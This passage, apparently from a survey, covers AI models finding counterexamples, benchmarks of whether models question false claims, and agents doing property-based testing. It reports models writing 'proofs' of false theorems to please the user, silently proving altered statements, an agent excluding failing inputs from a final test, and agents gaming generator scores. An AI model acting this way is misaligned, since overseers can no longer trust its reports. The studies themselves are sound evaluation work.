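The ten results also included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are determined by an algebra built from them. But at least five of the ten were general theorems, including an upper limit on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. So even in August, the models' results were more mixed than the best-known ones suggested.

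### Gowers on why counterexamples came first

Later that month, Gowers (2026) asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether language models have a special talent for counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, was one of the nine commentators on the unit distance result. He first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a counterexample could come from trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

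His post starts by explaining why "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes. This refutes the statement "for every N, some larger odd number is not a sum of three primes", yet nobody would call N a counterexample. The hard part was proving the result for every large odd number, and N came out at the end of the proof.

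Gowers compares this with a 1981 theorem of Efim Gluskin about normed spaces, spaces with a rule for measuring length. The distance between two of them measures how much the best linear match between them distorts lengths. An older theorem says that two n-dimensional spaces are never more than n apart. Gluskin showed that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional spaces at least cn apart. Gluskin's theorem and Vinogradov's both have the form "there is ... such that for every ... there is ...", but the hard part of Gluskin's proof was finding the two spaces, which he did by choosing them at random. So Gowers classes Gluskin's result as an example or counterexample and Vinogradov's as a theorem.

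Gowers calls an object a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe the statement it refutes. He doubts that many experts were confident that all groups are sofic, so he considers the non-sofic group an example rather than a counterexample. The Ramsey construction was a counterexample for those who expected exponential growth, but not for Gowers, who had once looked for such a construction himself.

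These distinctions count against the idea that models are especially suited to statements of the form "there is an x such that ...". Proofs often involve existence problems too. For example, a mathematician may need to find a quantity that distinguishes two shapes, or a stronger statement that makes an induction work. A model suited to existence problems should also be better at finding these.

Gowers thinks two other strengths explain the pattern better. Models know a great deal of mathematics, and they work so fast that they can afford many failed attempts. How much this helps depends on the method of search. He lists eight, and guesses which would suit models:

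| Way of finding an example | Gowers's guess |
|---|---|
| Try standard examples one after another | suits models |
| Combine standard examples, for instance by taking products | no specific guess |
| Leave the object unspecified, start proving what it must satisfy, and narrow it down | needs judgment |
| Try to prove that no such object exists, and see where the proof breaks | needs judgment |
| Make a guess, diagnose what is wrong with it, and guess again | needs judgment |
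| Build the object in stages, meeting one requirement at each stage | suits models |
| Choose at random and show that the choice probably works | suits models, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Show that the objects that fail form a negligibly small set | suits models |

He uses "judgment" to mean a sense of when an approach is making progress, which lets a mathematician abandon most branches of a search early. In August he felt that ChatGPT did not quite have this sense. Its replies repeatedly included the claim that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such replies there was no obvious progress.

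Gowers's comments on the unit distance result suggest a way to estimate how difficult a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving k bits of hints. Someone without the hints could try every possible sequence of them, so the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + t. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint. Without it, trying to both prove and disprove the conjecture at most doubles the work, but someone who is sure the conjecture is true may never look for a counterexample. Gowers suspected that an expert would need only a short sequence of hints to reconstruct the whole unit distance proof.

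The unit distance case fits his explanation well. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, read the model's reasoning and found that the model had quickly tried ideas from many areas, most of them attempts at a counterexample, until it reached the crucial one and developed it methodically. The Jacobian case shows that the search has to be through ideas, since a blind search through formulas would have been hopeless.

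Bloom's observation about human effort suggests another explanation. If mathematicians spend decades trying to prove a false conjecture, a fairly accessible disproof can go unnoticed, and whoever first looks seriously for one will find it. On this account, the pattern comes from which problems people left unsolved, and it would look much the same even if models were equally good at proving and disproving. The two explanations are compatible, because attempts that take little effort also make it worthwhile to search the unpopular side.

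### What the autumn results add

More disproofs came in the autumn, but they look less like the Jacobian formula. The algorithm from OpenAI's model refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis only if there is also a proof that it is correct and fast enough on every formula. An internal Claude model found such an algorithm too. It appears in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and also counts all the solutions of a formula.

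Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, helped check OpenAI's version. According to Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo called the first draft completely unreadable, and the group rewrote it before publication. Anyone can check the Jacobian map's three points in a few minutes.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was disproved in November. It concerns how many edges one must walk along to get from one corner of a polytope to another, where a polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that a polytope with n faces in d dimensions never requires more than n − d edges. For a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, that limit is three, and three edges always suffice. Francisco Santos refuted Hirsch's proposal in 2010 with a polytope that requires about 5% more edges than the limit.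 The polynomial version was only that some polynomial in n and d bounds the number of edges.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that the diameter of a polytope is bounded by a polynomial in its dimension and number of facets. An OpenAI preprint disproves it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. Researchers had been divided on the conjecture, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, so by Gowers's usage many of them would call this an example rather than a counterexample.

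On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as any problem in NP. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, added proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle.

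*Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Cracks a 69-Year-Old Geometry Puzzle* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google researchers and a colleague used Gemini 4 in November to prove that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came the same month. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) mentions an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis that Anthropic had published three months earlier.

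The Riemann hypothesis is an especially clear example of a conjecture that a search for counterexamples could not have settled. It says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. One such solution off the line would have refuted it, but the hypothesis is true, so there was none to find. By December, then, AI's best-known results included more than counterexamples. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

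Gowers's main argument survives this better than the idea of a special talent for counterexamples, because wide knowledge and fast search help with proofs too. His guess that humans would, for the moment, be better at surprising, conceptual arguments looks much weaker. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in his October post *The Mathocalypse*. (That is also a good example of an existence problem inside a proof.)

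Gowers had expected his remarks to date quickly. The pattern seen in August may have been real for the models of that time, since the autumn results came from a different model. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

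### The attempts nobody hears about

OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that the company gave no figure for problems on which it had spent that much without finding a solution. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, but this too describes only the successes. Wood similarly said in May that a published result leaves out all the times a model wrongly claimed a proof.

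Google DeepMind has published some of the missing figures on how many problems AI systems attempted, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* collects. In January, a team led by the company ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the price of each attempt, each solution cost about forty times as much on average. Models have improved a great deal since then, so success rates in late 2026 are probably much higher.

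Even a complete list of attempts would not show directly whether models are better at disproving than at proving. Suppose a share f of the conjectures they try are false, and that they disprove false ones at a rate d and prove true ones at a rate p. Then

disproofs / proofs = f·d / ((1 − f)·p).

Equal numbers of disproofs and proofs mean that the models are equally good at both if half the conjectures are false, but four times as good at disproving if only one in five is false. Nobody knows what fraction of open conjectures are false, and expert belief is a poor guide, as the unit distance conjecture showed.

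## Whether models try to refute a claim without being told to

Most mathematicians who worked on the unit distance conjecture were trying to prove it, which may have delayed its refutation. A model can miss a counterexample for the same reason. It may find one when a prompt asks for it, as in the benchmarks above, but never look for one when asked for a proof or an explanation. Most requests are of the second kind, because people who ask a model to prove a lemma or explain a bug rarely add that they may have the facts wrong.

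Researchers have measured this tendency in two ways. Some let a model choose its own tests while it works out a hidden rule, and others ask it to prove false theorems.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the original rule-discovery experiment in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The experimenter answered "yes" or "no" to each. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and a game might go like this:

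| Player's current guess | Test | Answer if the guess is right | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers going up by two | 8, 10, 12 | yes | yes |
| even numbers going up by two | 20, 22, 24 | yes | yes |
| even numbers going up by two | 1, 2, 3 | no | yes |
| numbers going up in equal steps | 1, 2, 10 | no | yes |
| numbers in increasing order | 3, 2, 1 | no | no |

The player could have kept trying triples like 20, 22, 24 forever and heard "yes" every time. Those are confirming tests, which should get a "yes" if the current guess is right. The player made progress with 1, 2, 3, a disconfirming test, which should get a "no."

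Of Wason's 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule, but only six got it right the first time they announced an answer. Those six had made 1.79 disconfirming tests for every confirming one, while the others had made 0.24, as Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify*. Psychologists called the preference for confirming tests confirmation bias and long treated it as plainly irrational.

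### When a confirming test can refute

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that this was too simple. Someone who says "my guess is the rule" is making two claims. The first is that every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. A counterexample to this would fit the guess but get a "no", so only a confirming test can find it. The second claim is that every triple that fits the rule also fits the guess. A counterexample to this would fall outside the guess but get a "yes", so only a disconfirming test can find it.

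| The guess is | Example of a guess | Example of a rule | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | even numbers going up by two | increasing order | disconfirming only |
| broader than the rule | increasing order | even numbers going up by two | confirming only |
| partly overlapping | all even | increasing order | both kinds |

Confirming tests work badly in Wason's task because 2, 4, 6 has so many regularities that people start with a guess that is too narrow. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance whether a guess is too narrow or too broad. An engineer who thinks that a program crashes on files over 1 GB needs to try more large files, in case some of them load, and small files, in case some of those crash too.

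### Eleven models play the game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eleven models, counting a model as two if it was tested both with and without thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Each game opened with a triple that fit four rules, including the hidden one. The triple −9, 55, −71, for example, contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of 3. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, and it won if any guess was right. There were 16 rules with five opening triples each, so every model played 80 test games.

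Under plain instructions, all eleven models made more confirming than disconfirming tests. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the success rate from 6% to 73%. The ratio is an imperfect measure because, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, a confirming test can also refute a guess. Some of the hidden rules are narrow, and a model that guesses "at least one number is prime" when the rule is "all three are prime" can discover its mistake only through a confirming test.

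Turning on thinking mode raised the success rates of the three Qwen3 models by 8 to 15 percentage points, but their ratios fell by more than half. So the extra reasoning helped without making these models more likely to test against their guesses. They may have drawn better conclusions from the answers they got.

The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites is an instruction to pick one feature of the example, construct a triple that is opposite in that feature, and test it. If the answer is still "yes", the feature probably doesn't matter.

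Dual-Goal renames the answers. Triples that fit the rule are "DAX" and all others are "MED", and the player has to find a rule for each. Even a player who only looks for confirmation then has a reason to try a triple outside the DAX guess, because it could confirm the MED guess. In the paper's sample games, the opening triple is (12, −36, −36) and the rule is "all even". A player with plain instructions guesses that the last two numbers must be equal, gets a "yes" for (2, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 6), and keeps the wrong guess. With Dual-Goal, the player tries (2, 4, 6), learns that it is DAX, and switches to "all even".

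| Model | Success: plain / Opposites / Dual-Goal | Ratio: plain / Opposites / Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 33% / 36% / 10% | 0.50 / 0.63 / 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no thinking mode | 21% / 38% / 20% | 0.37 / 0.50 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 41% / 61% / 60% | 0.14 / 0.54 / 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B, always thinking | 50% / 59% / 58% | 0.36 / 0.37 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, always thinking | 73% / 78% / 78% | 0.66 / 0.75 / 0.77 |

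The headline increase in average success with the prompts, from 42% to 56%, covers only the six models that think before answering. The other five averaged 19% with plain instructions, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Qwen3-32B with thinking off did particularly badly with Dual-Goal, and won its few games with its opening guess, before it had tested anything. Keeping track of two rules may be too hard for a model that can't reason before answering.

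### Training the habit in

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model or a better-prompted copy of itself. They recorded Qwen3 models playing 1,600 training games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained the same models to choose those tests when given only the plain prompt. Afterwards the models did about as well without the special prompt as they had with it. The 8B model gained most when it learned from the 32B model's games, which nearly tripled its success rate.

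Some of this carried over to the Blicket test, a task from developmental psychology. The player has to work out which objects are "blickets" and which combination of them switches on a machine when placed on it. The distilled models beat the originals, but distillation helped less than giving the originals a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task, which raised Qwen3-32B from 57% to 86%.

The researchers also tested the distilled models on competition mathematics, telling each model when its answer was wrong and letting it retry up to five times. The distilled 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, compared with 33% for the original model. On a harder set, it solved 40% compared with 30%. The 32B model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. These results are evidence that a distilled model more readily abandons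 a failed approach, but they don't show that it checks its own answers unprompted, because the researchers told it when it was wrong.

### Do disconfirming tests cause success?

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced numbers with categories of things and arranged the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. For example, a player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate) and guess "vertebrates". The hidden rule is "animals", and the player can discover that the guess is too narrow only by testing something that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game.

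GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding 75% of the rules, and only 27% of its tests were confirming. Among models without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, finding 41%, and the share of confirming tests ranged from 66% to 82%. Across all twelve models, those with a smaller share of confirming tests tended to find more of the rules (rank correlation −0.78).

A correlation across models could arise because stronger models both run a smaller share of confirming tests and win more games. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting a regression to all 1,200 games that gives each model its own baseline success rate. The estimated odds of winning are about a third lower when the share of confirming tests in a game is ten percentage points higher. This link may not be causal, since a difficult game could make a model both stick with a bad guess and lose. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat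 lost, it had also guessed a rule about spelling at some point, such as a shared first letter.

The two psychological prompts are better evidence of cause because they change only the instructions, not the model or the games. But changing the tests may not be the only way they help. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success by nine points while its ratio hardly changed, and it made the thinking version of Qwen3-8B write over 50% more per turn. Disconfirming tests probably help when guesses are too narrow, but how much of the improvement they account for is unknown.

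### Proving theorems that are false

A user who asks for a proof implies that the theorem is true, whereas a player in a rule-discovery game knows that its guess may be wrong. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a model turn them into plausible false theorems. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined these, leaving 504. The researchers then asked ten models to prove them. Another model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

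In one example, the original problem fixes a positive integer c and asks for all integer-valued functions f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards, for which f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The only such function is zero everywhere, but the false version asks for a proof that a nonzero one exists. No single example can refute this claim, so a model has to show that every such function is zero, or at least report that it can't find the requested proof.

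GPT-5 gave a "proof" of the false theorem in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.2%, although those two solved nearly the same share of the original problems (48%). On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original and 21.5% when it could, so lack of ability does not explain all its failures.

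Expert graders in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well models mark university-level proofs, described two failures involving false statements. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to disprove one statement, but did not draw that conclusion and asserted the statement anyway. GPT-5 Pro correctly identified a supposed theorem about minimum spanning trees (the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight) as false, but then "proved" a different false statement instead.

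BrokenArXiv moves the test to research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how its makers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper, alter it so that it contradicts the original, and give it to a model with the words "Try to prove the following statement". A model scores nothing for claiming a proof, half marks for silently proving a repaired statement, and full marks for pointing out that the statement is false or admitting that it has no proof. It loses a point if even the repaired statement contradicts the paper. The same platform also tests models on research questions with definite answers:

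| Model | Score on false statements | Research questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 58% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer questions almost equally well, but one scores more than twice as high as the other on false statements. This gap is some of the clearest evidence that a model's inclination to question a claim is separate from its mathematical ability. That inclination can also change quickly, since GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4.

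None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026, and older figures may no longer hold. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that 44% had largely disappeared, including six of the eleven about sycophancy (the tendency to go along with the user) and deception.

Having a model review its own proof helps only to a limited extent. On BrokenArXiv, up to two rounds of criticism and revision raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models mostly tried to repair the proof when they should have rejected the theorem. Petrov and colleagues got similar results with older models. Repeated self-checking cut Qwen3-4B's rate of false proofs by 12.5 points, while fine-tuning it on examples of good responses, mostly to false statements,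 cut the rate by less than 5 points. Choosing among 16 answers by the model's stated confidence barely helped.

### What to change in the prompt

The simplest change is to ask for a proof or a disproof. When *Beyond Benchmarks* tried this with 56 pairs of true and false research statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro called 61% of the false ones false, whereas it had scored 14% when asked only for a proof. It also recognised 81% of the true ones, so it was doing much better than guessing. GLM 5.1 got 49% of the false statements and 63% of the true ones right, which is close to guessing. Permission to disagree helps a model that can tell true from false, and does little for one that can't. All three models in the experiment still did better on true statements than on false ones, so a neutral question doesn't entirely remove the lean towards agreement. (On very easy claims it may be enough. In a small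 pilot in *FormInv* (2026), o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 correctly rejected every version of five false claims such as "every integer from 2 upwards is prime".)

Telling the model to check the statement before trying to prove it also helps. That instruction cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs on BrokenMath by 34 percentage points, to about 36%. Most of the improvement across models came from answers that proved the correct theorem instead without saying so. An overseer who skims such an answer may conclude that the original claim was right, so the prompt should require the model to quote the statement it proved and list any changes.

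The overseer should put the claim in a fresh conversation and not present it as the model's own work. When Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that a model appeared to have proposed a false theorem, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

For open-ended work such as debugging, the prompt can adapt Think-in-Opposites by having the model write down its current explanation, change one feature of a known case, predict the result and then run the test. Klayman and Ha's argument supports asking for some tests where the explanation predicts the fault and some where it doesn't. Dual-Goal is riskier because it worked badly for models that don't reason first.

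Any of these changes could make a model say "false" more often, and a test containing only false statements would count that as improvement. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8B model to judge research statements, using 3,026 matched pairs of true and false ones. On BrokenArXiv problems, which are all false, its score when asked to disprove them rose from 40% to 87%. On a balanced set, it rejected 79% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 claims were false, the model would reject about 54, of which only about eight would be false. Before relying on a new prompt, an overseer should try it on matched true and false claims and count the true ones the model rejects. For claims that a single case can refute, the overseer should also use the prompt to request that case, then check it and ignore rejections that come without one.

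## Testing code against stated properties

For code, property-based testing automates the search for a counterexample. A programmer states a property that a program should have, and software generates many inputs and checks the property on each one. Here H is the condition that the input is valid, and P is the property.

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced the method with a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. A library called Hypothesis later brought it to Python. The procedure has five steps:

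1. Choose a property. It may be a round trip (decoding an encoded message returns the original), an invariant (sorting a list never changes which items are in it) or agreement with a simpler program that does the same job.
2. Write a generator, which is code that produces random valid inputs.
3. Run the program on these inputs until one breaks the property or the time runs out. QuickCheck stops after 100 tests unless told otherwise.
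4. Shrink the failing input to a smaller one that still fails.
5. Report the shrunk input, with the property it breaks and a script that reproduces the failure.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a faulty quicksort. Quicksort takes the first number in a list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts the first number between them. The faulty version leaves out any other numbers equal to the first, so it turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. That output is in increasing order, so to catch the fault, the property must also require the output to contain every number as often as the input does.

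A generator that produces mostly trivial inputs can also make a passing test nearly worthless. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance, so 81 of the 100 lists that remained had at most one item. They fixed this with a generator that produces only sorted lists.

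### Shrinking a failing input

Randomly generated inputs are often long and messy. A shrinker proposes a simpler input, runs the test again, and keeps the simpler input if it still fails. On the faulty quicksort, the steps might be:

| Input tried | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 3, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | fails (the original input) |
| [3, 1, 3] | [1, 3] | fails, so keep it |
| [3, 1] | [1, 3] | passes, so go back |
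| [3, 3] | [3] | fails, so keep it |
| [3] | [3] | passes, so go back |
| [0, 3] | [0, 3] | passes, so go back |
| [0, 0] | [0] | fails, so keep it |

A shrinker that changes only one number at a time would stop at [3, 3]. To reach [0, 0], a shrinker has to try lowering both numbers together. An overseer can easily check either result by hand and use it to find the bug.

Shrinking began with Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, who added a function that lists smaller variants of a failing value. Programmers had to write this function for each new type of data, and it could easily produce invalid inputs. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) gives the example of testing a compiler with random C programs. Shrinking one of these programs can introduce undefined behaviour, for which the C standard allows any result, so the shrunk program is no longer a valid counterexample.

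Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking the random choices that produced the input. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains the method with a generator of trees that reads one random bit at a time. A 1 creates a branch with two subtrees, and a 0 creates a leaf. The program under test crashes if any branch has subtrees whose heights differ by more than one.

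In one example, Hypothesis built the first failing tree from 25 bits. It replaced long runs of bits with shorter ones, cutting the sequence to 15 bits and then to seven, 1011000. It then swapped two bits to get 1010100, because it ranks sequences of equal length in dictionary order and keeps the earliest. After each change, it rebuilt the tree and kept the change only if the program still crashed. It rejected 110010100, which gives a balanced tree, and 1011100, which runs out of bits before the tree is complete.

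Every input shrunk this way could have come from the generator, so it's valid if the generator is correct. But Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, compared three Haskell tools and found that QuickCheck's older approach was usually faster and produced counterexamples of similar quality.

### The chance of hitting a bug

If a share p of the generated inputs fails, the probability that n independent random tests find a failure is

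1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a tester runs the faulty quicksort on pairs of 32-bit numbers, with every value equally likely. The sort fails only when the two numbers are equal, so the probability that a test fails is p = 2⁻³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A million tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the bug, and an even chance takes about three billion tests. A list of twenty numbers contains 190 pairs, which raises p to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, but a million tests still have only about a 4% chance of finding the bug.

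Now suppose the generator copies the first number one time in ten. Then p is about 0.1, and a run of 100 tests misses the bug only about once in 38,000 runs. Someone who reads the code can see that it handles smaller and larger numbers but not equal ones, and write this generator. A language model can do the same for thousands of functions.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that an AI agent wrote. PostgreSQL, a database, has a function that returns the n-th value from a range of rows, and another that lists all the values in the range. The test checks that the two agree. Its generator chose each row's sort key from only five numbers and a blank, so rows often tied. The functions disagreed on an input with two tied rows, under an option that excludes ties. Keys drawn uniformly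 from all 32-bit numbers would almost never have tied.

### What agents have found

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that carries out the whole procedure (*Agentic Property-Based Testing*, 2025). It is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties, writes tests in Hypothesis and runs them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the bug is in the module or the test. It corrects faulty tests and reports the remaining failures.

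The researchers ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular packages, which produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. These percentages are rough because the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases (κ = 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A score from the model helped pick out the good reports. Of the 21 that scored highest, 18 were valid.

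One valid report concerned NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Samples from the Wald distribution can never be negative, so the agent tested whether NumPy's random samples met this condition. Some were negative because of a rounding problem. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, so the researchers submitted their own. They reported five bugs in all, and developers had merged three of the fixes by the time of the paper.

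The agent cost $5.56 per report, from which Maaz and colleagues calculate $9.93 per valid bug. That is probably too low, because they drew the sample of 50 from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. If the other 20% contained no valid bugs, the cost would be about $12 per valid bug and $22 per bug worth reporting. Human review costs more. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later phase in which three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, and a review took an hour on average.

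Naziri and colleagues ran almost the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases, compilers and system software. These are harder to test than Python libraries because many of their inputs are written in a special language. For example, the scheduling program cronie reads lines that say when to run a job. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model based on cronie's manual and compared its answers with cronie's. The answers differed for a job set to run every second day of the week, counting from Sunday. A cronie tool that lists upcoming jobs included a run at midnight on a Monday, which that schedule excludes.

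The researchers filed 180 reports from this agent. Developers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the other 68 had no answer yet. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and developers had fixed 23 of those. Other people had already reported the remaining 44, but only after the training cutoff of the model that found them, so the model can't have remembered them.

The rejection rate is low partly because a model first discarded failures that looked like false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every remaining candidate before filing it. In a separate, unfiltered sample of 30 failures, only nine were real bugs. Claessen and Hughes found a similar share with tests they wrote by hand, where errors were split about evenly between the generator, the stated property and the program.

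*Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a testing library in which agents write and improve the generators. An unattended run of about eight hours on five programs found 80 bugs for $330. The agents spent most of that, $195, working out which failures were real.

| Study | Programs | Reports or bugs | Human verdict | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 100 Python packages | 984 reports | 56% of 50 sampled were valid | $5.56 per report |
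| Naziri and colleagues | 10 programs in five domains | 180 filed reports | 109 confirmed, 3 rejected, 68 pending | not given per report |
| Keles, unattended run | 5 programs | 80 verified bugs | not given | about $4 per bug |

Code written by AI also contains many such bugs. *FM-Agent* (2026) used a related method, in which a model reasons about what each function should do and then runs tests to confirm the errors it predicts. It found 522 new bugs in large systems written by coding agents, which the developers had already checked with several kinds of testing and automated code review.

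### The bugs they miss

Studies of real software can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the software contains. Jing and colleagues therefore planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that the libraries' own tests miss and that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger. An agent gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails with the bug present and passes once the bug is removed.

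Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 83%, and the newer Opus 4.8 found 81%. The researchers had dropped problems on which Sonnet 4.6 and another model both found every bug, so recall would probably be higher on a less selected set.

Those scores come from a prompt that told agents to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation thoroughly. When the prompt asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs. It exposed at least one bug in 97% of the problems but usually stopped there, which is a fair response to that prompt, so an overseer who wants all the bugs needs to request them. Telling it to use Hypothesis and test the whole specification, without teaching it which kinds of property to look for, brought its recall back to 81%.

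With the fuller prompt, most of the misses the researchers examined came from generators that never produced the failing inputs. In 31% of the cases, the range of values was wrong. In another 31%, the agent had used a Hypothesis command that discards unwanted inputs, and had discarded the ones that would have failed. An agent can exclude failing inputs even after finding a bug. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported a failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and then submitted a final test that no longer generated the inputs that caused it. An overseer should therefore keep an agent's reports as well as its tests, and ask it to list the inputs it excluded.

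Different agents miss different bugs. Eight models, each run with two prompts, together reliably found 99.5% of the planted bugs, compared with 87% for the best single combination of model and prompt.

Automatic scores for generators can help, but agents can exploit them. In Keles's system, a programmer can list features that should vary across inputs, such as the length of a web address. Keles reports that agents sometimes raised such scores without making the tests better at finding bugs.

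Some properties are hard to test because the program doesn't show the behaviour in question. Cronie's manual explains which lines are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't print how it has read a line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so an agent tested a line by adding it after 1,000 settings. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs, but a fuzzer usually checks only for crashes and similar failures. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they record which parts of the program each input reaches and make small changes to the inputs that reach new parts. Checking only for crashes doesn't require anyone to state a property, but it can't detect wrong results. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported, 156 were wrong results.

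They also compared their agent's tests with specialised fuzzers, running both for 12 hours on the same machines. On two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and GrayC found 4. The agent's tests weren't written to find crashes, but they found 4 that neither fuzzer had found. The fuzzers also reached more of the compilers' code, although the comparison favoured them because the agent had written tests for only 30 features of each program. On selected PyTorch functions, the agent's tests reached more code than two purpose-built fuzzers. The two methods find largely different bugs, so a team with a good fuzzer has reason to use both.

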